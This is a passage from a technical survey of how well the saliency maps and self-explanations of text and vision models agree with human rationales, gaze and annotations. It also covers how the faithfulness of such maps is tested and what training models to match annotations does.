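For the reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle also computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation and Gradient×Input, which multiplies each token's gradient by its input value. The highest-scoring tokens were often structural, such as the marker that opens every text. In the news articles, source labels, dates and names, including "Reuters" and "CNN", also scored highly. The human rationales and the models' self-explanations contained more of the articles' ordinary wording about working conditions.

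These tokens don't all indicate the same problem. An opening marker is identical in every prompt, so it can't help the model distinguish articles that describe forced labour, although the model may need it to process the text. A news agency's name varies between articles and could be a shortcut, like the coloured patch beside a mole. An analyst could test this by replacing the name and checking whether the answer changes. Removing the markers and the instructions from the ranking before computing agreement makes sense, because they would otherwise take places in S that no human rationale could match.

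*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared attributions with self-explanations in models from 2023 and 2024. The results below are token-level F1 scores in percent, and each method was set to select as many words as people had marked. Gradient methods need access to a model's weights, so Fayyaz and colleagues could test GPT-4 Turbo only by prompting it.

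| Model and explanation | Pairs of sentences | Fact checking | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-explanation | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Gradient×Input | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning, self-explanation | 30.0 | 32.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning, Gradient×Input | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, self-explanation | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |

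Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attributions usually agree better with people. Across three open models and three tasks, an attribution method had the highest F1 in five of nine cases before fine-tuning and in seven afterwards. But they tried three attribution methods, which gave attributions more chances to score highest. On fact checking, the best result for Llama-3-8B was barely above chance.

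The effect of fine-tuning is more informative. As Llama-3-8B learned to classify pairs of sentences, its attributions moved closer to the human rationales and its self-explanations moved away from them. If the self-explanations reflected how the model classified the pairs, both should have moved in the same direction. However, Fayyaz and colleagues asked for the rationale behind the correct label. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B chose that label for only 38% of the pairs, so many of the early explanations were for an answer the model had not given.

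They also masked the chosen words and counted how often the model changed its answer. For the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on sentence pairs, masking the human rationale changed the answer in 51% of cases, compared with 46% for Gradient×Input, 22% for self-explanations and 28% for random words. The words people marked therefore affected this model's answers, which the F1 scores alone could not show.

Brandl and Eberle reached the opposite conclusion about self-explanations. In their tests, masking words from the self-explanations lowered the probability of the correct answer faster than masking the tokens with the highest attributions. They used other models, didn't fine-tune them, and examined only correct answers. Their comparison also favored the self-explanations. Self-explanations don't rank their words, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order in which masking had the largest effect, while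 the attributions kept their own order. Masking the self-explanations' words in random order had a smaller effect, so the search accounts for at least part of the difference.

Newer models also give self-explanations that are inconsistent with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude-4.6 and Llama-3.1 on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The models rated the importance of each feature and proposed changes that would reverse their answer. If both explanations were right, the changes should have involved the features rated as important. The match was poor for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1. Claude-4.6 was more consistent, but the match for individual tokens was weak in all three models.

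### Where people look to answer a question

Vision-language models take both an image and text, so the relevant evidence in the image depends on the question. When people see a photograph of a tennis match, they look at the floor if asked about the surface and at the player and racket if asked which game is being played. A single outline of the main object therefore cannot serve as the annotation for both questions.

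Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected a separate map for each question. Their dataset, VQA-HAT, covers about 60,000 question-image pairs. Participants saw a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and rubbed the mouse over regions to sharpen them. They were asked to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered 78.7% of questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals. The maps therefore contain nearly all the evidence a person needs, though they record what people chose to reveal to others rather than where their eyes went.

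Das and colleagues compare two maps by shrinking both to a 14 by 14 grid, ranking the 196 cells in each and correlating the rankings. The result depends only on the order of the cells, not on how sharply either map peaks.

Different people's maps for the same question had an average correlation of 0.623. The attention maps of two question-answering models from 2015 and 2016 had correlations between 0.246 and 0.264 with the human maps. The correlation was 0.497 for a model that predicts where people look in a photograph without seeing the question, and 0.458 for a map that marked the centre.

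Centre bias explains much of this result. When Das and colleagues kept only human maps that did not correlate positively with the centre, the gaze model's score fell to −0.063. The better question-answering model still scored 0.114 with its best map. Its attention contained some information about the question, but very little of it matched the regions people had revealed.

### Which word of the answer to explain

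The 2016 models chose one short answer, and most studies of text classification also restrict the model to a single label. Brandl and Eberle, for example, had the models begin their answers with a letter for the chosen option. A modern vision-language model may instead reply in full sentences. If asked what type of court a photograph shows, it might say "clay tennis court" and cite the orange ground and the lines as evidence. Every token in this reply has its own saliency map. The map for "clay" might highlight the ground, while the map for "tennis" might highlight the player.

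The analyst can explain one token or combine the maps for several tokens, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the map for "clay" puts 80% of its saliency on the ground and 20% on the player, and the map for "tennis" does the reverse. An equal average gives each region 50%. If "clay" counts three times as much because the question asked about the type of court, the ground gets 65%.

Earlier words also influence later ones. Once the model has written "clay tennis", it may produce "court" mostly from those words rather than from the image. A map that traced only the direct effect of the image on "court" would miss the visual evidence that led to "clay" and "tennis".

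*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) presents a method for explaining a vision-language model's replies. For each generated token, the method multiplies the attention weights in every layer by their positive gradients and follows the result through the layers to trace connections among the image, the question and the words already written. It then adds up the tokens' saliency maps, giving more weight to tokens that the model generated with high confidence and that draw more on the question.

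In one reply, the model listed the food in several dishes and wrongly included noodles. The map for "noodles" marked a region that contained nothing resembling them, and the token's low confidence reduced its weight in the combined map. This weighting makes the combined map cleaner but the mistake harder to see, so an analyst investigating an error should look at the individual map for the wrong word.

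Shen tested the method with Qwen-VL 2.5 (32B) on the open-ended questions in VQA-HAT that had at least three human maps, which he averaged. Besides rank correlation, he used normalized scanpath saliency (NSS):

NSS = average of (Rᵢ − μ) / σ over the locations i in B

Here Rᵢ is the saliency at location i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole saliency map, and B contains the 5% of locations with the most human attention. An NSS of 0 means these locations are no more salient than average, and an NSS of 1 means they are one standard deviation above average.

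| Method applied to Qwen-VL 2.5 | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| Attention combined across layers (rollout) | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |

Raw attention shows how the scores differ. Its saliency was above average where people had looked most, but its ranking of the rest of the image was almost unrelated to people's.

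The model is the same in every row, yet the correlation ranges from −0.153 to 0.250. An earlier study of other vision-language models used a different method, found a correlation of −0.20 and concluded that such models attend to different regions than people do. Shen argues that the explanation method produced this result. This is plausible, but his own result also depends heavily on the settings. He reports the result from the settings that performed best, and without the extra weight that GLIMPSE gives to deeper layers, its correlation drops to −0.167.

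GLIMPSE's correlation of 0.250 is also no higher than the scores of the 2016 models, and well below the 0.458 that Das and colleagues found for a map of the image centre. The comparison is rough because Shen used a subset of the questions and averaged the human maps. He reports no centre baseline, so it isn't clear how much of GLIMPSE's agreement with the human maps comes from the question.

A model may use what people looked at even when the correlation is low. When Shen removed parts of the image in order of human attention, the model's confidence in its reply fell slightly faster than when he followed GLIMPSE's ranking. As with the text rationales, the human evidence affected the model's output more than the overlap suggested.

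### Gaze and pointing in 2026

Human evidence is much noisier when it comes from gaze records. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the eye movements of 49 people as they described photographs or said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The average correlation between two people was only about 0.25 for the first task and 0.27 for the second. A model that scored 0.25 would be close to the human level here, but far below the human level of 0.623 in VQA-HAT.

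Christian and colleagues trained four small captioning models and averaged each model's attention over all the words it generated. Attention reached 81 to 89% of the human level in models that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, and 47 to 74% in models that used a transformer. The transformer scores were lower even though the researchers had picked the transformer's best-matching attention map from 32 candidates.

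However, the LSTM maps were diffuse and changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did, while the transformer maps changed more. A diffuse map that covers the places people usually look can score well without following the task closely.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) controls for this by comparing each model with people doing the same task and people doing a different one. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it listed the points they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find an object such as a stop sign or to remember the scene. Ten people viewed each scene under each instruction.

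When the object was present, Qwen's search points had an average correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people searching, but only 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising the scene. For Gemma, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.16. A general preference for the centre could not produce such a gap. A model can do well on these scenes just by finding the object, so scenes without it are a harder test. On those, Qwen's correlations were 0.45 with people searching and 0.19 with people memorising, which suggests that it can predict where people would expect an object such as a bottle to be.

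These correlations are much higher than GLIMPSE's, but they come from points the models listed themselves, which are a form of self-explanation. The correlations show that the models can predict where people look, not which parts of the image determine the models' answers. Zhang also made maps from the attention weights inside both models. These maps still changed with the task in the same direction as people's gaze, but they matched it less closely than the listed points did.

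## When the saliency map misreports the model

Shen's scores for a single vision-language model changed with the method that produced its saliency maps, so an analyst can't treat a map as a direct view of the model. A map must be faithful for its agreement with an annotation to show that the model used the annotated evidence.

For a classifier of moles, there are four possible cases:

| | The map marks the mole | The map marks something else |
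|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | The classifier used the mole. | The classifier used something else, such as the coloured patch. |
| Unfaithful map | The classifier used something else, and the map hides this. | The classifier may have used the mole, or a third region that the map also misses. |

An overlap score measures whether a saliency map matches the human-annotated evidence, but not whether the map shows what the model used. How much an analyst should learn from a match therefore depends on how often an unfaithful map would also match. With a skin-lesion classifier, for example, the map might highlight the mole even though the model relied on something else in the image.

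### What agreement is worth

Suppose 80% of the classifiers for some task use the object and 20% use the background. Suppose also that when a classifier uses the object, its saliency map highlights the object 90% of the time. When it uses the background, the map still highlights the object 50% of the time, perhaps because the saliency method tends to mark anything large or high in contrast.

Out of 1,000 such classifiers, 800 use the object, and 720 of these have a map that lands on it. Of the 200 that ignore the object, 100 also have a map that lands on it. If an analyst sees agreement, the probability that the classifier uses the object is 720/820, or about 88%, compared with 80% before looking at the map.

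If maps highlighted an ignored object only 5% of the time, 10 of the 200 would agree, and the probability would rise to 720/730, or about 99%. The table also shows the probabilities after disagreement and a case in which the map is worthless.

| How often maps land on an ignored object | Probability that the classifier uses the object, after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 30% |
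| 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the map lands on the object equally often whether or not the classifier uses it, so the analyst learns nothing.

The probability that a classifier uses the object also depends on how common such classifiers are to begin with. If only 20% of classifiers used the object, as might happen with a dataset full of coloured patches, agreement at the 50% rate would raise the probability to just 31%, so the classifier would probably still be using the background. Checking more photographs won't help if the method marks every mole simply because it is dark.

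To estimate these rates, researchers need models known to use or ignore the object. Human opinion about the maps can't replace such models.

### Why a convincing map is not a test of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They also object to using correct labels, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. They argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could distrust any answer when punctuation is highlighted, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the words the model used.

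The same imaginary system would also do well in a comparison with human rationales. The random content words it highlights for correct answers would sometimes fall inside the marked passage, and the punctuation it highlights for wrong answers rarely would, so overlap would be higher for correct answers. An analyst might conclude that the model makes mistakes when it ignores the evidence, although the maps contain no information about that.

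Tests that exclude human judgement need assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg find three behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so their maps should match.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so small changes to an input that leave the output alone should also leave the map alone.
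- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently, so removing the parts with high scores should change the output.

They don't endorse the third assumption, which fails whenever features interact. They expect researchers to find a counterexample to any saliency method, so they propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. An analyst of skin photographs would then need evidence about how faithful Grad-CAM is for similar lesion classifiers, not a general assessment of the method.

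### Randomization tests and models with known rules

An early test checked only whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and separately trained networks on randomly assigned labels. If the maps barely change, they don't explain what the original network learned. Such maps could still match human annotations. An edge detector, for example, could trace the border of a mole and match a segmentation well without using a classifier.

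According to the summary in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022), only a few methods passed, including Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM. Passing is a minimum requirement. It shows that the map responds to the model, but the map could still mark the wrong features.

To test that, Kim and colleagues trained networks to follow rules they had chosen themselves. Each image was a black square of 64 by 64 pixels that could contain a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all in random positions. The researchers assigned the labels by rules such as these:

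- Answer 1 if the large box is present, and 0 otherwise.
- Answer 1 only if both boxes are present.
- If the small box is present, answer 1 when the large box is present too, and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is absent, answer 0 for A and 1 for B.

The images covered every combination of objects for which the rule defined an answer. The researchers tested the trained network on new images that differed in a single object, so they could confirm which objects affected its answers. They then computed maps with ten families of saliency methods and measured the share of total importance on the objects the rule used. They counted a share above one half as a success.

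Most methods succeeded on average when the rule used a single object. But for every method, the share fell when the image also contained an object that the network ignored, because some of the importance went to that object. All methods did worse when the rule combined several objects. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method called DeepLIFT only just reached one half on average. Sample maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every visible object, and the large box sometimes appeared to be the most important object even though the rule did not use it.

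These results matter for the invented 50% because a mole is a prominent object on fairly plain skin, much like a white box on black, and a map may mark it simply because it is there. Vanilla Gradients passed the randomization tests but was among the weakest methods even for the simple rules, so passing those tests guarantees little.

White boxes look very different from medical photographs, but scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Using larger standard networks didn't change the results much. The researchers expect performance on real tasks to be even worse. That seems likely for photographs with many objects, but nobody can check it in the same way without knowing the rule an ordinary network follows.

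### A low score on chest X-rays

Doubts about the map also make low scores hard to interpret. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a toolkit that scores maps for agreement with annotations and for faithfulness, cites an earlier chest X-ray benchmark by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022). They measured how well seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, located signs of disease on several network architectures, and compared the results with a benchmark set by human experts.

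All seven methods did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, and it fell furthest short of the experts on abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the model or the saliency method could have caused the poor results.

Part of the pattern suggests a fault in the maps. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to follow a small or ragged outline, even if the network used exactly the right pixels. But Grad-CAM also located abnormalities better when the network was more confident, which is more suggestive of a fault in the model. An unsure network may not have found the abnormality, in which case an accurate map wouldn't mark it.

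An analyst could try to separate the two explanations by covering the abnormality in the low-scoring X-rays. If the network's confidence dropped sharply, it had been using the region and the map had missed it. If confidence stayed the same, the network either did not use the region or had enough evidence elsewhere.

Boggust and colleagues answer such doubts by pointing out that Shared Interest works with the output of any method, so it should improve as the methods do. This is a fair defence of the scores, which only measure overlap. But analysts benefit from a better method only if they can identify it, and they can't identify it by its agreement with annotations when they don't know what the model relies on.

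### Testing a map by removing features

Most faithfulness measures change the input according to the map and record how the model responds. Two of the best known come from the ERASER benchmark. Write s(x) for the model's score for its predicted class on the full input, and S for the saliency set:

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only S). A low value means that the marked features are enough to support the prediction.
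- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without S). A high value means that the prediction needs the marked features.

The two can lead to opposite conclusions when an image contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose a photograph contains both a coloured patch and a harmless-looking mole. One classifier gives "benign" a score of 0.95 if either is present and 0.05 if neither is. A second classifier gives 0.95 only if both are present.

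| Saliency set | Either cue is enough: sufficiency | Either cue is enough: comprehensiveness | Both cues are needed: sufficiency | Both cues are needed: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mole | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Patch and mole | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Healthy skin | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The patch is sufficient by itself for the classifier that accepts either the patch or the mole, but removing it changes nothing because the mole still supports the answer. The patch therefore looks as irrelevant as healthy skin if comprehensiveness is the only measure.

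A map that marked only the mole would match the annotation exactly and have perfect sufficiency, but the same classifier would still answer "benign" for a malignant mole with a patch beside it. The map's comprehensiveness of 0 means that something outside the mole is enough to produce the answer. An analyst should therefore compute both measures and look for a second cue when one is perfect and the other is poor.

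Insertion and deletion apply the same ideas to a full ranking of pixels. For deletion, the analyst removes pixels in order of importance and plots the model's score after each step. A small area under the curve is good because it means the score fell early. For insertion, the analyst starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

These measures can also disagree about the classifier that accepts either cue. Suppose one map ranks the patch first, the mole second and the skin last, while another ranks the patch first, the skin second and the mole last. If, for simplicity, each region counts as one step, insertion can't separate the maps, because the classifier's score reaches 0.95 as soon as the patch returns. Deletion rates the first map higher, because the classifier's score falls once both cues are gone, which happens sooner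 when the mole is ranked second.

Removing features also produces inputs unlike those the model learned from. A few isolated words rarely make a grammatical sentence, and ordinary photographs don't have grey holes in them. The score may drop because the input is unusual.

Sufficiency depends on how the model responds to missing context as well as on the quality of the marked words. Kamp and colleagues computed it for the same human rationales on several models. The rationale alone generally supported the right label less strongly than the full text did for BERT, but more strongly for ModernBERT, a newer network of similar size. Since the rationales were the same, the difference came from the models.

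Kamp and colleagues also expected models to do better on texts whose rationales were sufficient. For BERT and GPT-Neo, a small text-generating model, accuracy instead tended to be higher where the surrounding words had contributed most. This is partly a result of how they calculate sufficiency. They measure the surrounding words' contribution to the probability of the correct label, so it can be high only if the model gives that label a high probability on the full text, which makes a correct prediction likely. They propose renaming sufficiency "contextual impact", because it reveals more about the effect of the other words than about how informative the rationale is.

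### When faithfulness measures reverse each other

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a small example in which sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity each rank a different explanation best. Infidelity treats importance scores as predictions of how much the model's score will change. In this example, it is the squared difference between a feature's importance and the drop in the model's score when that feature is removed, averaged over all features, so lower is better.

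The model has four features and gives the full input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features that an explanation ranks highest.

| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
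| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But it has the worst sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. C has the best comprehensiveness for the same reason, since removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't a strange one.

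Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of importance scores has no definite meaning until someone decides how to read it. It could mean that these features are necessary for the prediction, that they are sufficient for it, or that the output will change by these amounts. Each measure tests one reading, so the researchers don't conclude that two of the measures are wrong. The right choice depends on the use, and they work through the case of American lenders, who must state the principal reasons for refusing credit.

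An analyst who fears that a patch in a photograph of a mole could by itself make the classifier answer "benign" should test whether the patch is sufficient for that answer. One who plans to use the classifier on photographs without patches should test whether the prediction stays the same when the patch is removed. An analyst can compute an overlap score such as IoU without choosing between these questions, so two people can read the same score as evidence for different claims about the model.

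The argument also limits what better saliency methods can do for Shared Interest. If a method improves on one measure and gets worse on another, the analyst still has to decide which measure matters more.

### Training a model to match the annotations

Some researchers add agreement with people to the training objective. The usual form, explanation regularisation, minimises

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

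Here the explanation loss measures how far the model's saliency map is from the human rationale, and λ sets its weight. Developers hope the model will learn to rely on the evidence people marked and therefore cope better with new data. Training needs a saliency method that is quick to compute, and many researchers use the attention weights in the network's last layer.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked whether the model's reliance on the marked words had really increased. They trained a model to classify the sentiment of short movie reviews, using one saliency method in training and several others to examine the result. The table gives an agreement score out of 100 for five methods. ALTI and DecompX trace information through the network's layers.

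| Saliency method used for the check | Ordinary training | Trained to match on last-layer attention | Forced to match on attention combined across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention combined across layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient×Input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

Training on last-layer attention more than doubled that method's score and left most other methods' scores unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network learned to reduce the explanation loss in its last layer, while the lower layers kept using other words. Training can therefore make saliency maps match human annotations more closely without changing which words the model uses.

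The last column shows that the other methods can detect a change in the network. When the researchers kept the explanation loss very low for a method that covers all the layers, the maps from every other method moved closer to the human rationales. The network probably did change this time, but its classification got worse. The F1 score fell from 93.0 to 90.8 on the original kind of review and from 91.0 to 89.6 on a separate collection of movie reviews.

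Training on last-layer attention had the opposite effect on the separate collection, raising F1 from 91.0 to 93.1. The network generalised slightly better, but there was no clear sign that it relied more on the marked words. Much of the gain came from fewer training runs going badly. A developer who saw agreement and performance rise together could easily assume that one had caused the other.

A score is therefore weaker evidence if the model was trained to achieve it than if the model never saw the annotations. Such training raises the chance that the map highlights the annotated evidence even if the model ignores it. As that chance approaches the 90% in the earlier calculation, agreement becomes uninformative. A second saliency method not used in training gives a better check.

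Kamp and colleagues also trained on last-layer attention, using four models and 14 versions of six tasks. Average performance improved on six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. Most of these improvements were consistent over repeated runs for BERT, but none were for GPT-Neo. BERT gained most at recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data, where its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The rationales clearly helped there, but BERT may not have relied more on the marked words, because Ferreira and colleagues found that a network could satisfy this kind of attention training superficially.

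In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) avoided this problem by leaving the saliency map out of the training. They gave the classifier the human rationale as a separate text and trained it to score the correct class higher on the rationale than on random words from the same document. They trained 30 versions with different balances between this goal and ordinary classification, then picked the ones that seemed the best compromise. The table compares some of these with the original models, using LIME to produce the maps.

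| Task and model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in agreement, AUPRC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Hate speech, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 |
| Hate speech, word-frequency model | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Movie reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Sentiment of tweets, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |

For the language models, agreement rose a little with almost no loss of accuracy. The word-frequency model gained the most agreement but lost more than nine points of accuracy. Resck and colleagues chose the trade-offs between agreement and accuracy using results on the test data, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new texts.

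They reply to the charge that pursuing plausibility is deceptive by pointing out that their method changes the model itself, not the explainer, so the map reflects a change in the model. This is a good reply as far as the design goes, and they support it with faithfulness measures. Sufficiency improved for most of the language models, while comprehensiveness usually got slightly worse. But training had made the classifiers familiar with short fragments, which are also the inputs used in the sufficiency test. The improvement might therefore show that the classifiers handle isolated words better, rather than that they rely more on those words when classifying a full text.

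Some ERASER models seem to avoid the problem because one component selects words and a second predicts from those words alone. A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), shows that such highlights can still mislead. In one example, a review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but finds its length disappointing. The selector could decide on "negative" because of the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", because that word will produce the same answer. Training the selector on human rationales would encourage it to choose a word that people would mark.

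The positions of the highlighted words can also reveal the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict the decisions of such systems from these positions alone. For one system on movie reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They note that the second component could therefore have used the positions, but that this doesn't prove it did.

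### Fake irises and the kind of human evidence

If agreement after training proves little, performance on new data is a more useful test. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network to detect fake or abnormal irises presented to a recognition system, such as printed images, artificial eyes and patterned contact lenses. They also trained it to match different kinds of human evidence. Each time, they left out one of seven types of attack and then tested the network on that type. They repeated every experiment 12 times.

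The table gives the average share of unfamiliar attacks that the network accepted as genuine when set to reject 1% of genuine irises.

| Evidence used in training | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| Segmentation masks of the iris | 78.9% |
| Regions marked by hand | 78.9% to 80.3% |
| Eye tracking, four versions | 67.1% to 69.5% |

Only eye tracking helped, and the best version used people's gaze while they formed a first impression, with stray fixations removed. It reduced the share of attacks the network accepted from 55% to 19% for printed irises, but the share rose from 23% to 39% for printed irises with patterned contact lenses. Overall, the network still accepted two thirds of unfamiliar attacks.

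Researchers most often score saliency maps against hand-drawn regions and segmentations, and neither improved detection here. Dowling and colleagues suggest that people who mark regions by hand leave out subtle textures that their eyes had rested on. The annotators had also been told to mark five regions, which may have led them to add unimportant ones or omit useful ones. Blurring the hand-drawn maps until they were as broad as the gaze maps didn't help, so breadth doesn't explain the result. However, the gaze maps and hand-drawn maps came from different studies with different instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of eye tracking.

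The lower error rate is evidence that gaze was a useful training signal. It doesn't establish that the network detects fakes from the places where people looked, because the training also adjusted the network's saliency map. A test that doesn't rely on the map would cover those places in new images and measure how much the network's answers change.

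## When the same region does not mean the same reasoning

Even if a saliency map marks exactly the features the classifier used, and these match the annotation, the classifier and the annotator may not have reasoned alike. The annotator may have marked more or less than people need to decide, and the classifier may have taken different information from the same region.

### What a box around a dog records

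A bounding box shows where an object is, which Boggust and colleagues acknowledge can differ from what a person needs to see to recognise it. A person may recognise a dog from its face alone, but may need to see a player or an ice rink outside the box to tell that a round black object is a hockey puck.

A classifier can use the same evidence as a person and still get a low score. Suppose the dog's box covers 50 cells of a photograph and its face covers 8. A classifier that used only the face, as a person might, would score 0.16 on both GTC and IoU, while one that used every cell in the box, including the tail and some carpet, would score 1 on both. Suppose the puck's box covers one cell, and a classifier uses that cell and 19 cells of ice, as a person might. Its SC and IoU would both be 0.05.

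An annotation can also leave out other good evidence. For example, Bang and colleagues describe equally accurate smile detectors, one of which rarely relied on the mouth. Boggust and colleagues expect overlap scores to become more precise as datasets record how people decide. Annotators already attempt to record this in datasets with text rationales, where they mark the evidence itself.

### Rationales that don't support their own label

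In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested human rationales for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two properties researchers usually test in saliency maps. Their six datasets differ in what the rationales contain.

| Dataset | Task | What the rationale contains | Average share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | Every attack | 19.1% |
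| SST | Judge the sentiment of movie-review snippets | Phrases that people had rated as strongly positive or negative, selected by an algorithm | 34.6% |
| Movie | Judge the sentiment of full reviews | Some of the evidence | 11.3% |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer about a text is right | The two to four sentences needed | 22.9% |
| FEVER | Check a claim against a Wikipedia passage | One continuous extract | 24.0% |
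| E-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | All relevant words | 25.2% |

A model that relied on the same words in two of these tasks could get different scores because the annotation instructions differed. In SST, nobody marked evidence for the whole snippet's label.

Carton and colleagues measure sufficiency as 1 minus the drop in the model's probability, so higher is better, unlike in ERASER's version. One FEVER claim gives 1997 as the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The annotated evidence includes the release date but not the album's title, and its sufficiency is only 0.005. In a WikiAttack comment, the annotator marked one insult but missed another. Removing the marked insult barely changed the prediction (comprehensiveness 0.001).

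A low score can also come from a flaw in the model. In an E-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. Those two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but their sufficiency score is only 0.002 because the model had not learned that sitting rules out lying down. An analyst who sees only the score can't tell this case from the one with the missing album title.

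In five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest. RoBERTa may use more of the surrounding text, or isolated words may confuse it more. When RoBERTa saw only the rationales, it became more accurate on MultiRC, where average sufficiency was 0.85, but less accurate on SST, where sufficiency was almost the same. Removing the unmarked text can evidently remove distractions as well as evidence.

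Some labels have no region to mark. If a WikiAttack comment contains no attack, the correct rationale is empty. IoU is then 0 for any saliency set that contains a word, and GTC is undefined because it divides by zero. A correct "no attack" prediction would count as sufficient context even if the model's reasoning was sound. An analyst should exclude these cases from the average or report them separately.

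Carton and colleagues also deleted random words from the rationales to see how quickly sufficiency and comprehensiveness fell. In the three datasets that classify a single text, the rationales were redundant, so RoBERTa often didn't need all the marked words. In E-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words depended more on each other. GTC doesn't measure this difference. If a reader marks "superb" and "wonderful" in a review, a model that uses only one of them has a GTC of 0.5 and good evidence for its answer. A model that uses only "laying" in the couch example also has a GTC of 0.5, but that word alone isn't enough to identify the contradiction.

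Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales can't simply serve as a gold standard. But the rationales for MultiRC, FEVER and full movie reviews scored well when judged by RoBERTa's accuracy, so it makes sense to check how reliable the rationales are in each dataset.

### When annotators disagree

Annotations also vary with the annotator, and people may agree only weakly with each other, as Brandl and Eberle found for claims about climate change and Christian and colleagues found for gaze. A model's agreement with people should therefore be compared with people's agreement with each other on the same task and the same kind of evidence. On the climate claims, the best model's agreement with people looked poor, but it was two thirds of people's agreement with each other.

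Gaze and deliberate marking are not interchangeable. In the experiments on fake irises, training with gaze helped the network detect unfamiliar attacks, while training with hand-marked regions didn't. But gaze data also includes places where people's eyes merely rested.

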